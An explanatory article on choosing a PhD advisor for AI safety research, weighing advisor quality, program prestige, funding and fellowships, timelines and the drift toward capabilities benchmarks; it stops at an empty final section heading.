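# Choosing a PhD advisor for AI safety research

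## What a PhD advisor decides, and who has given advice on choosing one

A PhD is a research degree in which a student spends several years on original work, writes it up as a dissertation and defends it before a committee. One professor, the advisor (in the UK, the supervisor), formally oversees the research. Many people who want to work on AI safety, the attempt to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, start with a PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI. Few professors work openly on safety, so an applicant may find that the strongest researcher available has no interest in it, or that the one who is interested teaches at a less well-known university. How much this matters depends on what an advisor decides.

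### What the advisor controls

An advisor's first responsibility is funding, at least in American engineering and computer science. Arizona State University's *Choosing an advisor* (2023), a short guide for engineering students, puts funding and equipment first among an advisor's responsibilities. It advises students to ask whether the professor has kept earlier students paid for a full five years, which new assistant professors cannot yet answer.

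The source of a student's funding also affects their research. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, by a computer science professor at Parenthetically Speaking, explains that a fellowship has few conditions, a teaching assistantship requires grading and helping students, and a research assistantship is usually tied to a specific project or grant. A student on a research assistantship therefore needs a topic that the advisor's grant can cover, which gives the advisor much of their power to approve or refuse a project. The Harvard Crimson reported in *'An Open Secret'* that students at Harvard's engineering school move onto research assistantships after their first year. From then on, they depend on their advisors for pay unless they win an outside fellowship or take on extra teaching. Students and advisors also have to agree on whether the student spends the summer with the group or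 takes an internship at a company.

Meeting time is harder to determine because offer letters rarely promise any. Adam Gleave, Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan wrote in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. They also warned that mentorship quality varies greatly between advisors.

Advisors usually make the final decision on who is listed as an author on a paper and in what order. In machine learning, readers who see a student's name followed by an advisor's assume that the student did nearly all of the work. Economists don't assume this, because in their field the student often does the laborious part and the professor the high-level thinking. A first-author paper in machine learning is therefore very valuable to the student, and of some value to the advisor. Gleave and colleagues note that universities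 judge professors partly by how well their students do, which gives advisors a reason to want their students to publish prominently and get good jobs.

An advisor also writes recommendation letters and makes introductions. Boston University's *CS 697* (2020), a course for new PhD students, includes both in the advisor's role, along with funding and research training. Employers expect a letter from the person who knows the student's work best, so a student who has fallen out with their advisor faces the awkwardness of explaining why they don't have one.

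When the relationship fails, a university has to replace several things the advisor provided, which shows how much depends on the advisor. Under MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support*, a student who leaves an advisor over an unresolved conflict gets up to one semester of pay from the department, without having to prove the conflict. A coordinator watches for retaliation and can help the student find other people to write recommendation letters. The former advisor may still ask the student to help hand over the work, usually for no more than 15 hours a week for up to four weeks. Students had campaigned for the program, and The Chronicle of Higher Education's *MIT Offers Financial Lifeline to Graduate Students Seeking Escape From Toxic Advisers* described its broader aim as redressing an imbalance of power. Advisors' power does have limits, and Arizona State University tells students that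 professors have little ability to "fire" them.

### Admission in the United States and in the UK

Many American computer science departments admit students to the department, and the students settle on an advisor later. Boston University, for instance, teaches students how to find an advisor after they have enrolled. The degree has no fixed length, but Parenthetically Speaking gives about six years as typical in a system where many students start straight after a bachelor's degree.

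Individual professors still do much of the choosing. According to Gleave (2020) in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, AI graduate students screen the applications, and the shortlisted ones go to professors whom the applicant has named or who work on related topics. One of his colleagues at Berkeley read 120 applications in a year, at about eight minutes each. For such quick readers, Gleave recommends starting with broad areas and then outlining a few specific topics, because something close to a full research proposal can put off a reviewer who does not share the interest. But in many departments, according to Parenthetically Speaking, an applicant without a clear area will probably not get in.

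The UK system runs in the opposite order. Gleave says the applicant contacts a faculty member before applying, works out a topic with them, and then submits a proposal of two or three pages. The degree takes three to four years. An applicant to a UK program therefore commits to a supervisor and a subject before working in the group, and has less time to recover if either turns out badly.

American students have more room to change their minds. MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support Proposal* (2022) noted that several MIT programs already supported students who moved to another group because their research interests had changed, without suggesting that anyone was at fault. But getting in has become harder. The Tech's *Federal funding cuts disrupt students' graduate school plans* (2025) reported that cuts at federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation, had led universities to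 shrink many graduate programs since the start of 2025. In response, some undergraduates applied to more programs and others did not apply. An applicant with only one offer can choose only among that department's advisors.

### Research leads and research contributors

The advisor matters more for some careers than for others. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021) divides jobs in technical alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) into research leads and research helpers, whom later writers call research contributors. Research leads generate and select research ideas and direct projects, while contributors mainly carry out projects that others have proposed.

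Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, writes that leads add value by picking good projects and leading them, while contributors add value by executing projects quickly. He admits that the roles overlap, since a lead needs some skill in execution and a contributor has to make some decisions about what to try next. At the time, DeepMind separated the roles by title, hiring "Research Scientists" and "Research Engineers", while OpenAI and Anthropic gave everyone the title "Member of Technical Staff".

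A lead depends above all on research taste, which Rogers-Smith defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. Gleave and colleagues explain that an advisor helps a student acquire it by giving quick feedback. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether it is promising and explain why. At that rate, a student who learned only from finished experiments would test about ten ideas in a five-year PhD, while one who brought a good advisor a new idea every week would have more than two hundred assessed. The student tries to predict the assessments and reasoning of the advisor and, ideally, of several other good researchers. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the advisor, which Gleave and colleagues treat as a sign of progress.

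The arithmetic somewhat overstates the advisor's value, because an opinion in a meeting is weaker evidence than a completed experiment. A student who spends years learning to predict an advisor with poor taste has also learned the wrong thing, which makes the choice of advisor even more important for a future research lead.

The choice of advisor matters less for a future contributor, who needs to be very good at programming and often at machine learning engineering. Even an excellent advisor may do little to teach the skills a contributor most needs. Gleave observes that advisors focus mainly on research direction, and that fellow students are "at best adequate engineers".

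People who accept this account still disagree about how much of a student's taste comes from the advisor. In June 2022, in the comments on *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shah disputed the view that improvement depends entirely on the advisor's taste and availability. The accompanying guess was that a PhD has a 70% chance of improving taste given a good advisor, and 20% without that assumption. Shah put both figures at about 95%, counting any improvement at all and thinking of a recent graduate who goes to Berkeley. He argued that students also learn from talking to one another and from trying many ideas quickly and seeing what happens, though he allowed that Berkeley itself might account for much of his optimism. Gleave made a similar point in the discussion of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, adding classes, senior postdocs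 and peer review. These are the impressions of people who did well in the system, and the percentages are guesses, but they make it hard to argue that students learn only from their advisor.

### Safety research, capabilities research and benchmarks

Safety research, as these writers use the term, looks for technical ways to prevent AI systems from behaving in ways people do not want. *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on finding work with a large social impact, describes several branches. One is interpretability, the study of why an AI system does what it does, in terms a person can understand. For example, researchers have examined how AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learns chess.

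Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Gleave's sample statement, meant to show applicants how specific to be, is a good example. It concerns programs that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. Such a program can store records of its earlier play and train on them, a technique called experience replay. The simple version picks records at random, with equal probability. The applicant in the sample proposes prioritizing the records that the program is worst at predicting, presumably because it has most to learn from them. If the idea works, the program will play better, but the proposal doesn't address whether the program is safe.

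The Atari games are also an example of a capabilities benchmark, a standard test of what AI systems can do. Researchers run each new learning method on the same games and compete for the best score.

The boundary between the two kinds of research is unclear. 80,000 Hours notes that much academic work relevant to safety isn't labeled as safety research, including work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). It also counts some measurement of capabilities as safety research, such as the nonprofit METR's tests of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. A prospective student therefore has to ask what each project would change if it succeeded, rather than sort projects by the lab's name.

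### Where the advice comes from

Five documents come up repeatedly in discussions of how to choose an advisor for AI safety research, and a small group of people wrote or checked all of them.

Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* is the oldest. He was then a PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, and had taken part in PhD admissions. He wrote it for people who were considering a career in AI research and wanted the technology to benefit society. It is dated July 2020 but mentions Anthropic and Redwood Research, which were founded later, so he must have revised it. Shah's FAQ followed in January 2021, for people who wanted to do alignment research. He says he knows Berkeley's PhD best, and he has since run safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind.

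Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 for readers who already knew the arguments for working on alignment but had not yet started. He said he expected to be wrong in places and did not know much about theoretical research. The 80,000 Hours review is undated but describes some of its facts as current in 2023. It is for a wider audience, anyone with a quantitative background who might move into the field, and 80,000 Hours rates the research behind it as "medium-depth". By the 2024 post, Gleave had become founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Ortega and McGowan drafted the text from conversations with him, and it mainly gives his opinions. The post is meant for people early in their careers who hope to become research leads.

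These guides draw on one another. Shah gave feedback on Gleave's first guide. Rogers-Smith says he "straight-up copied stuff" from several people, including Shah and Gleave, who both commented on his draft. 80,000 Hours describes its review as "in large part based on" Rogers-Smith's guide, and thanks Gleave and Shah for reviewing it. Gleave's 2024 post takes the idea of a research lead from Shah.

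For example, Rogers-Smith estimated, "very roughly", that an applicant needs a first-author workshop paper and a conference paper as about third author to have a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning program. 80,000 Hours gives the same pair of papers as its own rule of thumb. A student who reads both may think that two sources have confirmed the estimate, when there is probably only one estimate.

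The same caution applies to everything on which the five agree. Their agreement is closer to one well-informed opinion, formed largely at Berkeley, than to five independent ones. The overlap is unsurprising in such a small field and is not a sign of bad faith. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022 (with a range from 76 to 536), so anyone who wanted an expert reader would soon have come to Gleave or Shah.

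Most advice from outside the circle does not deal with safety. Mor Harchol-Balter's *Applying to Ph.D. Programs in Computer Science* (2003) draws on experience of admissions at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and MIT, and Gleave tells his readers to start with it. *AI safety applying to graduate studies*, the transcript of a November 2021 panel, is closer to the subject. Four PhD students working on AI safety, Stephen Casper, Rachel Freedman, Lewis Hammond and Pablo Moreno, discussed how to find a supervisor at a university where no professor works on safety, and whether to put safety work or a good advisor first.

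## How advisor quality compares with school prestige and first topic

### What frequent feedback is worth

The main reason to put the advisor first is that a mentor can give feedback faster than experiments can. Over five years, a student who gets a mentor's verdict every week will get about 250 of them, but will finish only 10 experiments. Few students will get that many verdicts. Gleave and colleagues recommend a minimum of an hour every other week, which would give 125, and students will spend many of those hours on problems with their current project.

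A mentor's verdict on an idea can be useful even if it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Suppose that half of all ideas are good, that a finished experiment sorts good from bad correctly 95% of the time, and that a mentor does so 60% of the time. Information theory measures evidence in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The 10 experiments would provide about 7 bits in total, and so would the 250 verdicts. If the mentor were right 70% of the time, the verdicts would provide about 30 bits. These percentages are invented, but they show that a mentor who is often wrong can still teach a student faster than experiments alone.

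But the sum treats each guess as independent, and one person's guesses aren't. A mentor who wrongly dismisses a whole line of research will dismiss it every week, whereas an experiment can give a result that neither mentor nor student expected.

The advantage also varies by field. Gleave and colleagues accept that lacking a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, because experiments there produce results quickly. The disadvantage is much greater where projects take a long time to build or where no experiment can answer the question.

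Some people with experience of a PhD doubt that the feedback happens. In the comments on Gleave and colleagues' post, someone with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that developing and evaluating research programs usually takes up less than 1% of a student's working time, and said most advisors are too stressed to do much training. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, lists slow feedback as a reason not to do one. Projects last months or years, and the supervisor may offer one meeting a week and know little about the student's area. Gleave's argument relies on the same rate of one meeting a week. The two sides disagree more about how a typical advisor uses the meetings than about how often they happen, and both conclude that mentor quality matters most.

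Even a good advisor may teach only part of research taste. Gleave and colleagues say that by default, a PhD trains students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. Students practice this second judgment mainly in programs where other people care about it. This is the best argument for also giving some weight to the topic and the department.

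### How the guides rank advisor, program and topic

The clearest ranking is in the 2020 guide, where Gleave tells applicants to give program quality more weight than the ability to pursue topics they consider important, and to aim for top groups. For an applicant who gets no offer from one, he thinks it is likely worth spending another year or two on research and applying again. He has four reasons:

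- Only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI. A second-tier university may have one excellent professor, but a student who goes there for that person has in effect committed to a topic, and students very often change topics.
- Much of the value of a PhD comes from conversations with other students in the program.
- In "hot" areas, it is hard to keep up from published work alone.
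- Prestige still seems to matter when universities hire professors.

Only the last of these is about prestige itself. The others are about the people a student would work with, so they apply equally to a strong department that few outsiders have heard of. The last matters most to students who want to become professors, and it is the only one for which Gleave cites research, a 2015 study of faculty hiring by Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore.

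Employers in AI safety seem to put a lot of value on assessments from safety researchers whose judgment they already know. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, found this when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees put little value on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS has an interest in this finding, because its fellowship provides assessments of the kind employers value, and it describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. Still, the finding suggests that a student with a famous advisor outside the field should also work with someone inside it before looking for a job.

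The four PhD students on AI Safety Support's November 2021 panel were less attached to top programs than Gleave. Rachel Freedman had aimed for places such as Berkeley and Stanford because she knew of people doing safety-relevant research there. By 2021, many more labs accepted such work, and she thought a top-four program was worth the effort only if all the labs an applicant wanted were in those four. She also pointed out that a well-known university can be short of money. Her department at Berkeley had at one point run out of desks and had no usable Wi-Fi for most of that semester.

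Stephen Casper gave two more reasons not to focus on only a few programs. AI safety was unsettled enough that an interesting post on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers publish, could change how people thought about a research direction. Remote collaboration had also become common, and he had worked on two papers with someone he had never met. These points weaken Gleave's case about fellow students and unpublished knowledge, but they apply more to safety research, where much of the discussion is public, than to a crowded area of machine learning. Pablo Moreno, the panelist from a university where "no one really knows about AI safety", recommended applying to top programs anyway, because applicants judge their own chances badly and have little to lose. He had applied from an unknown university in Spain and got into master's programs at both Oxford and Cambridge.

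The panel mostly favored a good advisor over one who works explicitly on safety. Moreno called a good supervisor the most important thing, partly as protection against burnout. If safety work was out of reach, he suggested choosing an advisor who could teach skills useful for it later, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error). Casper thought applicants could overrate the safety label, because many papers differ from explicit safety papers only in framing and emphasis. That may be too generous to ordinary machine learning, since many of its projects would only make systems more capable. Lewis Hammond said students should "fairly strongly prioritise" good advisors over safety relevance, but he was discussing undergraduate research, where the aim is to get into a good graduate program. His advice is harder to apply to a PhD, which takes up several years of a career.

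A good advisor is often not the most famous one. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, advised students starting research to look for someone really good at supervising, since very famous supervisors usually have little time. Rogers-Smith gives the same advice about early projects in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, and adds that students should work on whatever interests the supervisor, because that brings the most feedback. Hammond warned that in a busy or high-profile professor's lab, postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD) may do most of the supervising. This can work well, and for the start of a PhD, Gleave and colleagues suggest working closely with a postdoc, a senior student or a junior professor with plenty of time.

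The guides give the first topic some weight, but less than advisor quality or school prestige. 80,000 Hours says that a topic that seems useful for safety is probably better for the student's career, all else equal, and that the research itself might do some good. This is a reason to choose the more useful topic when offers are similar, but not to accept a worse supervisor for it. Gleave and colleagues think it is fine to spend the first year or two on other people's ideas and on projects unrelated to safety. Rogers-Smith is stricter about the PhD as a whole. He thinks it looks much better if the student can do work that helps alignment directly or builds toward it, and worse if it ties the student to a topic they doubt.

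A first topic does little harm if the student can leave it after two years. That depends on whether the advisor allows it and whether the department has other professors worth working for. A student admitted to a large department can therefore worry less about the first topic than one who joins a single professor's project.

Gleave and colleagues also think that working as a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than doing a PhD at a low-ranked program where nobody works on safety.

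### Whether a bad advisor is worse than no PhD

A weak advisor may do worse than teach too little. A commenter on Gleave and colleagues' post argued that many PhDs teach students things they would be better off not learning. The commenter listed bad research methods, incentives to commit fraud, a possessive attitude to ideas, and a style of writing meant to sound clever and hide what is going on. The commenter accepted that good programs exist, but thought applicants should do something else if they can't find an advisor who does clear, honest, high-quality work and treats colleagues with integrity. In that case, the commenter wrote, "almost any other job" would be better preparation for research.

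Gleave agreed with much of this. He said students should never join labs that put publication above everything, ignore fraud or hide results that fail to replicate. He thought there were enough honest advisors that nobody needed to compromise.

Gleave disagreed about what happens to students whose advisors fall short, because he had seen plenty of them become fine researchers. A PhD teaches habits that don't require a brilliant advisor, such as comparing a new method with a baseline, repeating an experiment from several random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the result is. Gleave often finds these habits missing from the work of people in AI safety who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

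The first part of this reply is convincing for an advisor who is mediocre or absent, since reviewers and other students can teach the same habits. It is less convincing for a student in a dishonest lab, where the pressure comes from the person who controls their pay and references. Gleave admitted that he could not tell what would have happened otherwise to the students who turned out fine, and that "the admission process to the PhD might be doing a lot of work here". If strong programs admit people who would have done well anywhere, their graduates' success proves little about the training.

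### Evidence from the dismissals in Nazi Germany

The same problem affects any simple comparison of students from strong and weak departments. The post *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* suggested finding people who were undecided about a graduate school offer and asking them to let chance decide, though its author called the plan "slow and daft". Something close to this experiment happened in 1933 and 1934, when the Nazi government removed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors from their posts, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). They included some of the most eminent mathematicians of the time. Because the government chose them for reasons unrelated to how promising their students were, a researcher can compare students in departments that lost good professors with students elsewhere and attribute much of the difference to the loss.

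In *Quality Matters*, the economist Waldinger (2010) estimated how a department's faculty quality affects its PhD students' careers. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations. If quality followed a bell curve, an increase of that size would move an average department ahead of about five-sixths of the others.

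These effects are substantial, and selection is unlikely to explain them. They are also effects of people rather than of the university's name, since the dismissed professors left while the universities kept their names and at least some of their reputation. For an applicant choosing between a prestigious program and a strong group, this is some evidence for the group.

The study is less clear about whether the advisor or the department caused the effect, because its figures describe the quality of all the professors a student might have learned from. Times Higher Education reported that the dismissals did most harm to the later careers of students whose own supervisors were highly cited, which fits the view that the advisor matters most. But highly cited supervisors also provide contacts and recommendations, so this doesn't show that the harm came from losing training in research taste.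 And citations measure how good a supervisor is as a researcher, which Leike and others distinguish from having time for students.

A companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the dismissals to study established scientists and found a different result. The quality of a professor's co-authors strongly affected the professor's output, but the quality of their local colleagues had no effect. The paper concludes that the local department matters much more to young researchers, who do not yet have a professional network outside their university. Perhaps a student today can partly make up for a weak department by finding collaborators elsewhere early, as Casper did.

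Waldinger's estimates are probably larger than the effect a machine learning applicant faces today, for two reasons. Mathematicians in the 1930s had no online papers or video calls, so they must have depended more on the people around them. Students who lost their advisor halfway through a degree also suffered a disruption that students with a mediocre advisor from the start do not. In addition, Waldinger measured publications, posts and citations, and a student could do well on all of them without doing anything for AI safety. The results therefore support choosing good researchers to learn from, but they don't show which first topic to choose.

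### How short timelines change the choice

The usual plan is to learn from the best available advisor and turn to safety later, which assumes there will still be time for safety work. In 2018, Leike told Wiblin and Harris that people should switch once they felt confident in their skills, perhaps late in the PhD or after it, and that many were in too much of a hurry.

Gleave and colleagues estimate that it takes about five years to become a research lead. In March 2024, they wrote that this looked unattractive to anyone who expected transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, within five years. Someone who expected it in ten would still have about five years to contribute. One commenter objected that people confuse "in ten years" with "within ten years", which could mean next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future, and that if a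 PhD tripled the quality of someone's work, it could be worth having half the time.

Both comments are right, and which one matters more depends on the numbers. Suppose that safety research stops being useful once transformative AI arrives, and that a PhD takes five years and triples the value of each year of research after it. If transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, a person who starts research now gets ten years of work, and a PhD graduate gets five, equivalent to fifteen. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, the person who starts now can expect five years of research. The graduate can expect 1.25 years after the degree, equivalent to 3.75, so the PhD is the worse choice.

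But this assumes that the student does nothing useful during the PhD. On average, the student would have 3.75 years of research before either the degree ended or the AI arrived. If each of those years were worth a third as much as a year in a safety job, the PhD would be as good a choice as the job. Short timelines therefore make the first topic much more important. They strengthen the case for choosing a good advisor who will allow safety work in the first year over a brilliant one who will allow it only in the fourth.

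80,000 Hours thinks transformative AI is plausible by the end of the 2030s, but it argues that the decision to do a PhD does not depend much on timelines. It says that fit with a particular job or program matters more than delay, that people spend their first couple of years in any career learning the basics, and that a student can do useful work during the degree, depending on their mentor, work environment and choice of topic. So its argument supports a PhD in safety better than one spent only on learning.

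AI progress is also changing which skills are worth learning. In late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that AI agents now wrote entire features for them. The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and would care more about research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. A student who starts in fall 2027 and takes five or six years will graduate in 2032 or 2033, after that period has ended. These are employers' guesses, but they are a reason to prefer an advisor who trains judgment over one who mainly needs someone to run experiments.

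Automation could also weaken the first argument for prioritizing the advisor, which is that a good one can quickly guess whether an idea will work. If AI agents cut the time to test an idea from six months to two weeks, a student could run 130 tests in five years, about one for every advisor meeting at Gleave's minimum. The student would then rely less on those guesses and more on advice about which questions to test. A student who wants that advice to be about safety needs someone nearby who thinks about it.

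A student can limit the risk by planning to reconsider. 80,000 Hours notes that dropping out is relatively easy if timelines turn out shorter than expected, and Leike thought that students in the United States could leave with a master's degree after about two years. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes how its author decided before starting to review the choice later, and left when the time came.

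## Freedom to work on safety, and pressure toward capabilities benchmarks

The case for putting a good advisor first assumes that the student can work on safety at some point during the degree. That depends not only on the advisor's permission but also on the terms of the student's funding, the available computing power, the other people in the lab and the tastes of conference reviewers.

### What settles a student's topic

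Most students start with their advisor's research questions. On the AI Safety Support panel, Rachel Freedman advised applicants to look at a professor's recent work and present their own interests as an extension of it. This is good advice for getting in, but it also means the first project will probably resemble the advisor's last one.

A grant can limit the topic more strictly than the advisor does. The *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot*, a 2026 program of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, offers universities money for four-year PhDs that combine AI with another science. All the research must relate to the department's list of national science and technology challenges. Students must also do research at a national laboratory or government research facility, and in industry. The university applies for the money, so it has accepted this range of topics before the student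 arrives.

Computing power affects which safety topics are practical. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, says mechanistic interpretability is much easier to do outside industry labs than scalable oversight, which seeks to use more powerful models to produce better training signals. This is probably because oversight research needs large models and the means to train them, while a student can study the inner workings of a small model with little computing power.

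Outside funders can help only a little. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* pays $7,000 a year for conferences, travel and computing combined. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the whole sum would pay for one high-end AI chip for 2,800 hours, or just under four months. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which closed to applications on May 3, 2026, offered computing support and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems. Credits let a researcher test how a leading model behaves, but not examine how it works inside. Stephen Casper pointed out on the panel that a student without any computing power can still write a survey paper.

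Casper also thought applicants pay too little attention to the other people in a lab. He thought a broad range of topics and interesting students to work with were a great reason to apply, even if the advisor does not focus on safety. A student with an interested labmate can share the programming and has an ally in persuading the advisor to support the project.

Students also need topics that conferences will accept, and major conferences do accept safety-related work. Zhijing Jin, who held a Future of Life Institute *Technical PhD Fellowship* and is now an assistant professor at Toronto, has published on cooperation among AI agents at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Casper recommended that students frame safety topics as near-term problems when talking to people who do not share their concerns. He thought students should be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models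 as about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

This framing becomes a problem if the student starts to choose projects by it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, counts preventing self-driving cars from crashing as research on existential safety only if the work belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. A student can describe one project both ways if it is actually part of such a plan.

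### What a student's own fellowship changes

A student who has their own funding does not need a topic that fits the advisor's grant. The advisor also risks less by agreeing to an unusual project.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* accepts applications all year from any country. The grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, and lists a PhD in machine learning as an example of what it would fund. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and transcripts, and usually get an answer within about six weeks. They can apply before they know which universities will admit them.

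Coefficient Giving's program is meant for people who can't find enough funding elsewhere, or whose funding comes with significant restrictions, such as limits on research focus or teaching requirements. A student whose only offer is an assistantship on an unrelated grant therefore has a good reason to apply. A student who already has unrestricted funding may get nothing, and the funder may change a grant if the recipient later receives other income.

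American students can also apply for the National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship. The 2026 call closed to computing applicants on October 20. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*, a guide from the University of Illinois Chicago, gives the stipend as $37,000 a year for up to three years, which the student can use over a five-year period. The fellow owes no service in return and can take the award to another university. Three years is about half of a typical American PhD, so a student could spend the early years on the advisor's grant and save the fellowship for safety work. But the award has become harder to get, with 1,500 recipients expected in the 2026–27 competition, compared with about 2,500 a year in the past.

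Some fellowships pay for research but not living costs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship provides $7,000, another $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. It doesn't cover tuition or include a living stipend, so most fellows will still depend on an assistantship. Current PhD students and those who plan to start in 2027 can apply until December 20, 2026. The fellowship lasts a year and is renewable while the fellow's research stays on cooperation problems involving AI systems. The foundation generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person, which rules out a large part of safety research. The 2025 round offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition, according to the foundation's *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*.

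The Future of Life Institute's fellowship gave students even more independence. It covered five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 annual stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses. However, fellows had to agree to give half of their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they took a job at a company that the institute considers to be racing toward AGI without pushing for strong regulation. The institute counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among these companies. It took no applications in fall 2026 while it reconsidered the program, and has not said when it will decide.

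With less of this money available, a student starting in 2027 is more likely to depend on the advisor's grant, and therefore on the advisor's attitude to safety.

### Advisors who work on safety, would supervise it or only tolerate it

Ngo thinks a shortage of mentors is what limits alignment research, so people with little experience should look for the best mentor they can find. In 2023, most of the best researchers and mentors were not working on alignment, so the best choice might be someone outside the field. But Ngo adds that because PhDs are long and AGI might arrive soon, the mentor should be "excited about supervising some kind of alignment-relevant research".

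An advisor who already works on safety can judge both whether an idea will work and whether it would matter. But safety researchers have favorite approaches too, which may limit the student's freedom. Ngo thinks many newcomers overrate cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants by working with them. A student who agrees could be unhappy with an advisor devoted to that approach. However, Freedman reported that students at CHAI, where the approach was popular, had a lot of freedom to set their own agendas.

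An advisor who does not work on safety but would gladly supervise it can offer most of the same training, but can't judge whether the result would matter for safety. Gleave and colleagues suggest getting that judgment elsewhere, by attending safety workshops, working from a safety hub in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, or interning with a safety team. They recommend writing one- or two-page proposals for the best ideas. Safety researchers can then comment on whether the work would help, and other AI researchers on whether it is feasible and technically interesting.

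If an advisor only tolerates safety as a side project, the student has to do it in their own time. Casper thought this could still be useful, since a good blog post on AI safety might be worth listing on a resume. But the advisor gives side work little feedback, and it may not count toward the dissertation. It can show employers that the student is interested in safety, but it is unlikely to make them a research lead.

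Students can easily mistake an indifferent advisor for one who would supervise safety work. Gleave and colleagues say that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on "pretty much any research topic". This freedom may be enough for a student who has other mentors. For everyone else, Ngo's stricter requirement is better. The reason to choose an advisor outside safety is to learn from them, and a student will learn little from someone who approves a topic and then takes no interest in it.

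Pablo Moreno recommended checking whether the advisor lets students attend AI safety camps and conferences, and asking current students how happy they are and how much freedom they have. A refusal would be a clear warning, because students in ordinary labs meet other safety researchers at these events. Permission is weaker evidence, since an advisor can approve a week at a workshop and still expect every paper to be on the lab's usual subject. Applicants can learn more by asking whether safety work could become a dissertation chapter and whether they could do it in paid hours.

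### How an advisor can steer a student toward capabilities benchmarks

A student can end up working on capabilities benchmarks even if nobody in the lab opposes safety research. The steps below are inferred from academic incentives rather than measured.

Suppose a student joins a lab that builds programs to play Atari games. The advisor suggests a change to the learning method, and the student's program beats the best published score. The result is easy to publish because reviewers already accept the games as a test and can see the improvement in a single table. If the student had instead studied whether the program behaves safely in unfamiliar situations, they would have had to find a way to measure that and persuade reviewers that both the question and the measurement were sound.

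The paper helps the student get a job and helps the advisor win a grant. In the application, the advisor promises to extend the result, because funders have more confidence in a lab that has succeeded at something similar. The new grant pays the student for a few more years, if the work stays close to the proposal. The lab now has the code, the trained programs and the experience to run the games efficiently, so another paper on them takes much less effort than a first paper on anything else. After three or four papers, the student has a reputation, co-authors and recommendation letters in a field they never really chose.

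The advisor may give sensible career advice at each of these steps, which makes the pressure hard to notice or resist. Gleave and colleagues similarly say that many PhD students waste their freedom on "safe, incremental work" and that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact, though they are not writing about benchmarks in particular. There is also some pressure away from benchmarks. Companies have far more computing power than universities, so an academic lab that competes with them for the highest score will often lose, and a sensible advisor may prefer questions that companies neglect.

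The Future of Life Institute counts developing benchmarks as existential safety research if the benchmarks make it easier to work on problems that matter for existential risk. Making AI systems more competent in general does not automatically count. Before starting a project, a student can ask what anyone would learn about safety if the benchmark score did not go up. If the answer is nothing, the project is probably capabilities research.

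### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A benchmark with "safety" in its name may have the same problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarizing many related measurements, to combine each of many language models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the results on each safety benchmark followed that score. On many of the benchmarks, the results followed it closely and also rose with the computing power used to train the models.

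On a benchmark like this, next year's larger model will probably do better even if nobody has worked on its safety. A student could spend two years on an improvement that ordinary progress would have brought anyway, and publish it as safety research.

Such a benchmark may still be useful despite the correlation, because more capable models may be safer in some respects, for instance by making fewer factual mistakes. The study also compares different models, so it can't show how a particular technique raised a particular model's score. A student can test that directly by measuring general ability before and after applying the technique. If the safety score improves and general ability does not, the technique is much more likely to have improved safety specifically.

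### Starting outside safety and switching later

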